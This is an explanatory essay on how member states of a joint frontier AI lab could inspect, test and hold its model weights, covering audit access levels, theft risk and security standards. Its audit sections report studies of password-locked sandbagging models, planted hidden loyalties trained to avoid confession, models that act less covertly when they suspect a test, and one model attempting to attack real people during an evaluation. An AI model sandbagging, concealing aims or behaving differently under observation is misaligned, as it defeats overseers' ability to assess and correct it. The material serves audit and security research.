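# Member states' rights to inspect a joint AI lab's models, and the case for a single secured copy

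## What a joint AI lab is and why its members disagree about access

A joint AI lab is one that several governments fund and govern together to train frontier models, which are AI systems at or near the limit of what the field can do. Each of these governments is a member state. One of them is also the host state, which has the lab's computers and the trained model on its territory. Advocates usually cite CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

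The case for pooling resources rests on cost. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) briefly argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but several together can keep some technological independence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the case in more detail. The memo, whose 29 authors include several at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, addresses "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and computing but not enough of either to stay at the frontier alone. It puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. It projects that the price of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the price of the computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion, though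 it warns that such estimates are shaky. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Countries can therefore save money by training one model together and each paying for its own use.

Sharing costs also leads to the dispute over access, because the members pay for one training run and its result, a single set of numbers, has to be stored somewhere. Abecassis and colleagues suggest a few core facilities, fewer than there are participating states. Some members, and perhaps most, would therefore have paid for a model stored in another country.

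No group of governments is known to have trained a frontier model this way, but seven European countries announced that they will try when they launched EFAI in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency presented it as a step for "sovereign" European AI research (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). EFAI is a non-profit that combines public computing time with €800 million in private pledges over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as more than €1 billion and the start of operations as the second quarter of 2027. That funding is well under the $2.8 billion that Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading training run to cost in 2027, so EFAI will probably not compete on scale at first,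 and it may not intend to. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from a French news report, describes an "open" laboratory for new kinds of AI architecture, such as models of the physical world. Most disputes about access disappear if "open" means that EFAI will publish its models for anyone to download, but its seven governments will face all of those disputes if it keeps its strongest models closed.

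### Why the weights are the thing to guard

The members would be arguing over the model's weights. These are the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs are good. They hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusal to help with a cyberattack.

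A model's weights are hard to guard because they are ordinary digital data. A copy works as well as the original, and because copying leaves the original in place, the owner may never notice a theft. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Nobody can recall the weights once they have been copied, because a thief or former partner can promise to delete the file but keep a duplicate, and no inspection can show that no duplicate exists anywhere.

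By contrast, a company that offers a model as a service can cut off access to it. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the only way to comply immediately was to disable both models for all customers. The company did so that day, even though it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people. It could do this because customers had only sent questions to machines that Anthropic controlled. If customers had held the weights, Anthropic could not have cut them off. This gives a security officer about the best argument for keeping the weights in one place, and gives a member state that is not the host about the best argument against it.

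The phrase "a single copy" needs some care here. No widely used model runs from one file. Two terabytes of weights fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, before there is any room for the work itself, and one such group of chips can answer only so many people at a time. A lab with millions of users therefore runs many identical duplicates side by side and keeps backups as well. What "a single copy" means is a single custodian: one organisation controls the building, the machines and the encryption keys, and every duplicate stays within that control. A second copy, in the sense that matters, comes into being when another holder has a full set of weights that it can use without asking. (One custodian need not mean one government, since engineers can encrypt the weights and split the key among several members.)

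### Four things a member may ask for

The mildest request is to see the results of the lab's own tests. A government asks for them because, without knowing what the model can do, it cannot tell whether it is getting less than it paid for or whether the host has something it has not mentioned. A security officer will rarely refuse outright, but will want to hold back results that are close to being instructions, such as a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards or a list of software flaws that the model has found in a bank's systems. Governments and companies already make this distinction in public documents. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine states and nine companies signed on 9 November, the signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format. The member must still rely on somebody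 else to choose the tests, run them and decide what is sensitive. The host's staff may even have run the tests on a version of the model that other members never get to use.

Members ask to run their own tests because they fear being given a weaker version of the model. The simplest tests need only black-box access, which means sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs. Abecassis and colleagues list degraded service and the selective withholding of frontier capabilities among the things a leading AI state can do to countries that depend on it, and a host could do the same to its partners. A member with a private set of hard questions could put them to the model every week and compare the scores with the lab's published ones. This would catch a crude downgrade, but not a host that recognises the testers' accounts and gives only them the full model. A drop in scores can also have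 an innocent cause, such as a new safety filter.

The security officer objects to letting testers ask the model a large number of questions, because the answers can be used to train another model. This practice, called distillation, can reproduce some of the model's abilities without access to its weights. The officer will want to vet the testers, cap the number of questions and log them all. But the host can learn from the log exactly what a member is worried about. A defence ministry, for example, will not want other member states to see it testing how well the model finds flaws in the ministry's own radar software.

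A member may also ask for white-box access, which means access to the weights and to the model's internal activity as it runs. It fears that someone may have planted hidden behavior, for example making the model give subtly worse advice when it detects that the user is a particular government. Questions alone might never trigger that behavior. Abecassis and colleagues give a similar warning about renting foreign computers, whose owners could insert vulnerabilities or manipulate how the model behaves. Their warning concerns outsiders, but a member whose model runs in the host's building is in much the same position towards the host. The security officer answers that anyone who can read all the weights is close to being able to take them, and that the inspector will also learn how the lab built the model. The second concern matters more than it would in other industries because AI labs protect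 their methods mainly as trade secrets rather than patents, as Abecassis and colleagues note. So the officer will offer something like an inspection in the lab's building, on the lab's machines, after which the inspector leaves with a report.

Members may fear that the host is secretly using the model, for example for its own intelligence service. Inspecting the model cannot settle this. Running a model does not change its weights, so they hold no record of who ran it or why. To check for secret use, a member would need access to the machines and their records, which a host may find more intrusive than an inspection of the model.

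The last of the four requests is for a copy of the model. Only this request addresses the fear of being cut off, and it also addresses the fear that the host reads and keeps the sensitive material members send to the model. A copy still does not give a member full independence, because it needs a data centre to run in, and the chips for that are in practice American, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. It also becomes outdated as soon as the lab trains the next version, unless the agreement promises that one too. And a member with a copy still cannot tell what the host does with its own.

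The security officer objects to handing over a copy because it is the only kind of access that cannot be withdrawn. Thieves will target the new holder if its security is worse than the lab's, and if the holder removes the model's safeguards, nobody else can restore them. Signatories of the Paris Declaration acknowledged that danger for models whose weights are public, and it remains when the holder is a government. Drafters can make the choice less stark by releasing copies late or only to licensed holders, but they eventually have to decide whether it would be worse for a member to lose access to the model in a crisis or for the model to leak irreversibly. Host and non-host members seem unlikely to weigh those risks the same way.

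### What the Blueprint leaves to the founders

The published plans for a joint lab do not settle how members would get access to its models. The Blueprint promises members "guaranteed AI access", and it ranks a joint lab above buying American models or subsidising a national company in large part because of that guarantee. But in note 30 Abecassis and colleagues leave the founding members to decide whether to license the models, have a central body run them and give members access, release them openly, or combine these approaches. They assume licensing only for illustration. Elsewhere they suggest that licensing rights and access could grow with each member's contribution, as at CERN, and they set aside the question of where the model runs once it is trained.

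These options give members very different kinds of access. If a central body runs the model, it is the only custodian, and members' access depends on the host's willingness to honour its guarantee. Open release gives everyone a copy, including the members' rivals. A licence could let a member either use the centrally held model or hold its own copy of the weights. A government that joined because it was promised "guaranteed access" could therefore find that it can use the model only while the host provides it.

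Open release is also hard to reconcile with another part of the memo. Abecassis and colleagues argue that bridge powers cannot rely on open models released by others, because once these become dangerous enough, security agencies in the leading states will press to stop their release. That seems right, but if the joint lab reaches the frontier, its own models will be just as dangerous, and its members' security agencies may press to stop their release too.

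They do offer a reason to worry less. A single state, they write in note 33, faces few internal constraints on restricting access, whereas "member states with differing strategic interests" make "blanket withholding harder to sustain". This is plausible, since a host that cut off all its partners at once would lose their money, their researchers and probably their computing power, and would know this beforehand. But the argument covers only blanket withholding. Members with differing interests may be content to see one member lose access, particularly if it has fallen out with the rest or fallen behind on its payments. The argument also requires the other members to have some leverage over the host. Votes on a governing board give them some, but a vote cannot by itself restore access to a model running in another country. Note 33 therefore gives a reason to expect withholding to be rarer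 in a joint lab, but it gives a member little to rely on if withholding happens anyway.

### What governments asked for in 2026

When Abecassis and colleagues warned of a "full cut-off" in November 2025, the nearest example they could offer was a cloud outage. A real cut-off came seven months later, with the directive of 12 June. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company considered the finding minor, called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access.

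Foreign governments and institutions had been getting some access before that. The principle went back at least to 2023, when the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* announced that leading companies and nations had agreed on a role for governments in testing models before and after release. In the weeks before Fable's launch, the UK government's AI Security Institute had joined the US government and others in trying to break the model's safeguards. Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, had gone to selected organisations in "more than 15 countries", including power, water and healthcare bodies that used it to check their own systems. The European Union was still seeking access to study it. These last details come from *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

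None of this protected anyone on 12 June. Britain's testers had the kind of access that a member of a joint lab might demand, but the order's terms shut out British nationals along with everybody else. An agreement that grants a right to test a model does not automatically grant a right to keep using it. The clause about employees should worry drafters even more, because a host state that issued an order in the same words could bar the other members' staff from a lab their governments were paying for.

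The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in the French town of Évian three days after the order. According to the same Reuters report, representatives of several countries discussed with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The diplomats who described the plan had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies. Rose (2026), in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, reported that the leaders also put the idea to the heads of the AI companies. The summit ended with a joint statement promising closer cooperation on AI, according to B.T. (2026) in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, which also noted that the G7 has no formal powers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported that the closed-door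 lunch with the company heads produced nothing binding. China made a counter-offer the same day, when its top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation that Beijing was setting up (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*).

The Évian talks were about using models, but in September a larger group of states asked to examine them. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway started the initiative. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, "with qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission backed the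 call at its launch on 21 September. The Dutch government published it a day later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, then counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them.

The call does not define "sufficient" access or say who decides that an evaluator is "qualified". A few thousand questions may be enough to assess some risks, but finding a planted behaviour may require access to the weights. In November, Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but the United States did not. The declaration's wording on developers' duties is weaker than the call's. Developers are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". The declaration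 cites the Évian meeting as groundwork, but none of its commitments entitles a signatory state to use anyone's model.

Governments that own no frontier model may have to accept the qualifier "where appropriate", since they are asking a favour of companies outside their jurisdiction. Members of a joint lab would have paid for the model, so each could reasonably want to know who decides what is appropriate and whether the host can overrule that decision.

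## Listing what each member needs to check, and the access each check requires

A right to inspect the joint lab's model means little until the agreement says what inspectors must confirm. The members' fears come down to doubts about five claims the host would make: that the model's dangerous abilities are what the lab reported, that it has no hidden aim or loyalty, that every member gets the same model, that the lab trained it as agreed, and that the host has no undeclared use or copy of it. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. An inspector who watched the data centre for a year, for example, would not learn whether the model favours one country's interests.

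Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made an early and detailed case for deep access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They count three things as part of white-box access: the model's weights, its activations (the numbers that flow through the model as it works), and fine-tuning (a little extra training on new examples). They use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to the lab's code, training data, documents and internal test results.

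Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is not enough, because nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs, so a phrase that triggers bad behaviour can escape every test. The tester also cannot tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the filters around it, and a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Developers may still prefer shallow audits. Their paper quotes Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than access to source code, including input/output auditing.

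Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any process on the model but not copy it. Of the fourteen audit techniques they list, it permits every one that full white-box access permits. A member can therefore get white-box evidence without having its own copy of the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by contrast, argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. The two positions are compatible. At the time, the value of each further level of access was still largely guesswork, and Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, complained that decision-makers had little data on what each style of access lets people do. Later experiments have supplied some. The table below relies on them for the claims about the model, and on argument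 for the claims about the host, where there is little evidence.

| Claim | Least access that could settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do at least what the lab reported | Black-box queries | Abilities that the member did not test |
| The model can do no more than the lab reported | White-box access, including fine-tuning | Tasks for which nobody can supply a correct example |
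| Every member gets the same model | Monitoring of the data centre, with a signed record of the software that answers each member | A single model that treats members differently |
| The lab trained the model as agreed | Training records, with repeats of selected stretches | Unforeseen effects of data that the members approved |
| The host makes no undeclared use of the model | Monitoring of the data centre, covering every chip and every account | Use small enough to fit in the margin of error |
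| The host keeps no undeclared copy | Monitoring of the data centre from the start of training; no later check is enough | Copies that got past the monitors |
| The model has no hidden aim or loyalty | None is enough; white-box access with training records goes furthest | The claim itself |

A member can't complete any of these checks from documents alone, because the documents are the lab's own account. The member still needs them, because it has to know exactly what the lab claims before checking anything.

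### Claims about what the host does

White-box access to the model helps little with checking claims about the host's conduct. The most useful work on these claims is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which considers rival states such as the United States and China rather than partners in one lab. To show that testers examined the same model that users get, Scher and Thiergart propose checking that the tested and deployed models have identical weights and code, with the help of protected hardware that runs only code both sides have approved. They doubt that existing chips would withstand attack by a well-resourced state.

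In a joint lab, this check would have to cover more than the weights. Filters, hidden instructions and a limit on how long the model can reason may also affect the answer a member receives. A host could degrade the service by making any of these more restrictive, without changing the weights. A member that noticed a drop in its test scores could not tell which of these layers had caused it.

To check how the lab trained the model, a member would need the training data, the code and the snapshots of the weights saved during training, because the finished weights contain no readable list of what went into them. The lab could falsify all of these records. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to test them: a data centre registers everything its chips do, and a verifier repeats some of the declared work on machines that both sides trust. They propose this to prove that nobody is conducting a forbidden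 training run, but it could also work here. Inspectors would start from one snapshot, repeat the declared steps and check whether the result is very close to the next snapshot.

Random spot checks would probably miss a planted behaviour, which is what members fear most, because planting one takes little data. In an experiment described below, researchers did so with 6,000 sample conversations, half of them ordinary. If tampering affected one stretch of training in a thousand, an inspector who repeated fifty stretches at random would have about a 5 percent chance of finding it. It seems better to repeat the last rounds of fine-tuning in full, because a small set of examples can change a model's behaviour a lot at that stage. Either way, the members need machines that they all trust with the lab's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

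The same register of chip activity could expose undeclared use. If the records account for nearly all the hours the chips could have worked, few are left for a secret project. But Scher and Thiergart designed this method to rule out large training runs, and secret use needs far less computing. If a centre has 10,000 chips and its records account for 95 percent of their time, the missing 5 percent is equivalent to 500 chips running full time. That is far too few to train a frontier model, but at 32 chips per duplicate, it is enough to run 15 duplicates of a trillion-weight model day and night, and an intelligence service could do a lot with those. Counting chip-hours also can't detect the host's agents sending their questions through an ordinary account. To catch that, someone has to see who is behind each account, and the other members may not want anyone looking at theirs.

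Nobody seems to have a finished tool that lets outside authorities see how developers use their systems internally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists secure infrastructure for this purpose as a subject for research.

To check that no one has copied the weights, monitors can only watch the ways out of the data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside with strong security and monitoring the centre closely, which works only if monitoring starts before the weights are worth taking. They expect most of the technical methods to need years of development, but people can do some of the checking in the meantime. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras, and members can interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Partners in a joint lab could arrange these things now, and probably more easily than rivals could.

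### Abilities that the model does not show

A member can check that the model is as capable as advertised by setting it hard tasks and marking the answers. Confirming that it is no more capable than that is harder, because a low score can mean either that the model cannot do the task or that it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might sandbag because of a fault in its training. A host might also train it to sandbag unless given a secret password, so that the other members underrate what they have paid for.

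In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a project led from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up almost exactly that case. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar had 70 billion weights but imitated a model with 8 billion unless the prompt began with a string of reserved symbols. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. The three honest models included decoys, such as one that overused double negatives and one that sometimes switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic.

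A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. The team had the models' weights and could read their internal activity, but could not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared Cedar, a sandbagger, the only one fit to deploy.

The blue team then had another 80 hours, in which it could also fine-tune the models on up to sixteen correct examples per test. Cedar's scores jumped after a single example, which revealed that it had been hiding its ability. The team also correctly cleared one honest model, but it dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak and ended with two right out of five, slightly worse than the average from random guessing. It ran out of time before it could try fine-tuning on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so afterwards, one correct example restored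 Oak's full performance too.

The blue team had the weights from the beginning, but reading the models' internal activity helped little. Simple classifiers of that activity flagged one sandbagger, but they also flagged the decoy habits, and the team did not trust them. The team's results improved because it was allowed to alter the model. An agreement that let inspectors look at the weights but not train them would leave out the part of white-box access that worked best here.

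Fine-tuning sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score after fine-tuning does not prove that anybody hid anything. This may not matter much to a member worried about danger. That member mainly needs the score after training, since a thief with the weights would train them as well.

Someone also has to supply the correct example. In the game it came from a stronger model. A frontier lab may not have a stronger model, in which case experts would have to write the example by hand. Taylor and colleagues used only ten models, including those in an easier trial game, and one blue team. They warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model arrives at through its own reasoning.

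### Models that suspect a test

Any test of behaviour assumes that the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere, but recent models often work out that they may be in a test. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests a model's aims and conduct rather than its skills. AISI presented this work in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. According to the same report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

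The 96 percent figure does not show whether considering the possibility changed how Mythos 5.2 behaved. The forum writer cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's own report on the model does not settle this either. Readouts of the model's internal activity linked test awareness to one of its choices in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of the direction or size of the effect on those choices.

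An experiment on an older model, o3, gives some idea of the size of the effect. Apollo Research, which tests models for the leading labs, worked with OpenAI to edit o3's reasoning and describes the results in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When the researchers removed the passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Suspecting a test therefore cut covert actions by nearly half in one comparison and by about a quarter in the other. Testers also cannot count on the model to state its suspicion. In an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unspoken test awareness in 6.5 percent of cases and spoken awareness in only 0.8 percent.

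Tests that see only outputs are less informative when a model may suspect it is being tested, but how much less depends on the purpose of the test. Bad behaviour in a test is still evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In replays, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence even when the model believes the setting is artificial. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence, because it may only show how the model acts when it thinks someone is checking. Tests of ability are affected least, at least when the model succeeds, because it cannot fake finding a software flaw that it is unable to find.

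Black-box results are no longer "guaranteed to be faithful" to a frontier model's behaviour in practice, though *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* could still describe them that way for AI systems in 2024. According to the forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

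Apollo's remedy is to give evaluators deeper access, including the raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning, versions of the model with weaker safeguards, and the means to suppress the model's internal signs of suspicion during a test. Apollo does this kind of testing professionally, so it has an interest in evaluators getting more access, but the o3 experiment supports its recommendation. Apollo also proposes a parity rule that would suit a joint lab. Outside evaluators would get whatever access the lab's own testers had, unless the lab could show that the evaluators did not need it or could do as well without it.

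Members' ministries will also send the model a great deal of real work, which outside testers usually don't have. The model is less likely to treat this work as a test, so officials who reviewed a sample of its answers for trade or defence advice that favoured the host might catch bias that a formal test would miss.

### Searching for a hidden loyalty

In a 2025 study from Anthropic, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, trained it to conceal that objective and had four teams look for it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, earning high marks in training without doing the task as intended. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but the exercise included no benign models of the kind Taylor and colleagues later added, so it could not measure how often auditors wrongly conclude that a model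 is hiding something.

To get a larger sample, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion weights and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either sample conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was correct.

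With an ordinary chat window, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best black-box tool, which used a helper model to write many text fragments for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58 percent. The white-box tools did worse, raising the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models and lowering it by three or four points on models with the stronger concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a noisy tool can distract the agent from questions that would have worked.

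These results undercut the assumption that looking inside a model will reveal more than questioning it well, but they qualify Casper and colleagues' argument more than they refute it. The best black-box tools require control over the raw text that the model continues. An ordinary chat service does not offer this, so a member with a customer's account could not use them. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a better investigator might have learned more from the readouts. The comparison also left out training records and fine-tuning, the method that caught Cedar.

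One of the planted behaviours made the model give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while it behaved normally with everyone else, much as a host's model might flatter one member's officials. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation worked, because it then produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that tool the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. All the members could therefore be using identical weights, with a signed record to prove it, and still get different treatment.

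The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2 percent of the time on average, and no tool beat the chat window by more than 2.1 percentage points. A state that wanted to hide a loyalty would presumably train for concealment at least that carefully. Real cases may be even harder to audit, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with a small amount of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than an aim that developed gradually.

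A search that finds nothing can prove little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a member thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the host planted something, and its inspectors find nothing. If their method catches planted behaviour 58 percent of the time and never flags a model with nothing planted in it, the member's suspicion should fall to about 4.5 percent. If the method catches it 22 percent of the time, the suspicion should fall only to 8 percent. Repeating the search helps less than one might hope, because the method tends to miss the same behaviours each time. With the chat window alone, the agent found one planted behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in only 17. Real methods also flag models with nothing planted in them, and the blue team wrongly flagged all three of its honest models.

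White-box access can improve these odds, but it cannot yet provide proof. Nobody can read everything a model will do from its weights, so inspectors who find nothing may still have missed something. If the agreement made payment or release depend on a certificate that the model has no hidden aim, inspectors would have to certify something they could not know. The agreement could instead require them to report which searches they ran, what access they had, and how often the same methods detect deliberately planted behaviour. Casper and colleagues asked for much of this in 2024, because nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditors' access and methods.

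## Estimating how the risk of theft grows with each copy

Members can get most of the evidence described above without holding the weights, but some will ask for their own copy. Drafters therefore need a rough estimate of how much each extra copy adds to the risk of theft.

A simple formula gives a starting point. Suppose that k holders each have a copy, and that each has the same probability p of losing it to a thief in any one year, whatever happens to the others. One holder gets through one year safely with probability 1 − p, so all k holders get through t years safely with probability (1 − p)^(kt). The chance of at least one theft is what remains:

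1 − (1 − p)^(kt)

Nobody knows the true value of p, so these figures are invented. If p is 2 percent, a single holder has about a 6 percent chance of losing the model to theft within three years. With nine holders, the chance that at least one of them loses it is about 42 percent. One theft is enough to do the damage, because every copy contains the whole model.

One careless holder can greatly increase the total risk. If one of the nine has a yearly risk of 10 percent and the others stay at 2 percent, the total rises to about 55 percent. Excluding the careless holder lowers it to 38 percent, while excluding four of the careful ones lowers it only to 43 percent.

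A member asking for the ninth copy can correctly point out that it adds less than 4 percentage points to the total risk of theft, whereas the second copy added more than 5. But that member gets the whole benefit of its copy, while all nine members bear the loss if a thief takes it. Members deciding one by one will therefore probably ask for more copies than is best for the group.

### What the formula leaves out

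The formula assumes that the holders' failures are unrelated. In practice they would probably run much the same software on the same kinds of chip, so one unknown flaw could expose them all at once. For a given p, the formula therefore overstates the risk from nine copies. If half of each holder's risk came from shared flaws that exposed everyone together, the three-year figure for nine holders would be about 26 percent rather than 42. This is little comfort, because shared software may also raise p. Attackers will work harder to find a flaw that opens nine sites than one that opens a single site.

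The formula also treats theft as random, but thieves choose their targets. A capable intelligence service would target whichever of the nine holders had the worst security, so strengthening the other eight would achieve little. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. One is to find an additional, less secure copy, which works even if the security around the main copy is otherwise comprehensive.

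With a single site, by contrast, every attacker has the same target. The site may also hold more than the weights, such as the next model in training and the questions that members' ministries send. Its p could therefore be well above 2 percent. But p would have to reach about 17 percent a year to match the risk of nine holders at 2 percent each, and the members could spend on securing one site what they would have spent on nine.

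The value of p is also unlikely to stay the same for three years. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier tests and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. If the yearly risk per holder started at 2 percent and doubled each year, the chance of at least one theft over three years would be 13 percent with one holder and 73 percent with nine. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own flaws, so the risk may not rise this way for every holder, but it probably would for one that was slow to adopt them.

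A holder can't infer much about its own p from having no known thefts. According to RAND, state-backed intruders usually stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, and officials told its researchers that the public never hears of the vast majority of major state operations. The formula is therefore better for comparing arrangements than for predicting a theft.

There is a little direct evidence. RAND counts at least one case, and perhaps two, in which a model among the best of its day leaked irretrievably. Meta's model leaked after the company sent the weights to outside researchers, and an employee of an early customer leaked the French company Mistral's. Two cases prove little, but in both the weights seem to have leaked through someone the developer had given a copy to.

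### A common scale for security

Drafters who want to control how well holders protect their copies, and not just the number of holders, need a scale for security. The usual one comes from the same RAND report, which drew on interviews with about thirty experts in security and AI. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

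| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of what it adds to protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and limits on access |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, with every copy on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
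| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a fully isolated network, except for models in use |

An agreement could require every holder to meet SL4, for instance, which would reduce the risk from the weakest holder more than limiting the number of copies would. But even SL5 describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, so some would still succeed. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

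The security levels mostly assume that the thief is foreign. RAND warns that protecting weights is significantly harder in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. In a joint lab, this warning applies to the host, which can send its own officers into the building. A high security level gives the other members little protection against that.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since set out what a site would need to meet it. The lab would keep the weights in small enclaves that run almost no other software, on a network with no external connection. Any link between two sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data. A physical limit on the connection out of each enclave would prevent a thief from removing the weights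 even if every other defence failed.

The limit works because a model is much larger than its answers. At 100 kilobytes a second, a site could send out roughly 16,000 words every second, but two terabytes of weights would take about 230 days to transfer out. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. In either case, the limit protects only the site that has it, and each new holder would have to build the whole arrangement again.

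It is hard to say where the leading labs stand on this scale in 2026. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker on data-centre security said that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though the practice was probably disappearing. A lab that allowed this would not even meet SL2.

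In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI labs could reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two to three years through private investment. SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. This indirectly suggests they did not think labs had generally reached SL3. Their estimate is not fully independent of the scale, since two of them also worked on the 2024 report. Three work for a company that sells security testing to AI labs.

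If EFAI, the European lab due to open in the second quarter of 2027, kept to the same timetable, it would reach SL4 in 2029 or 2030 and SL5 in 2032 at the earliest. A new government-backed lab might go faster because it can design its building for security from the start. Even so, it would probably have models worth stealing before it could protect them from a determined state.

### Insiders at every holder

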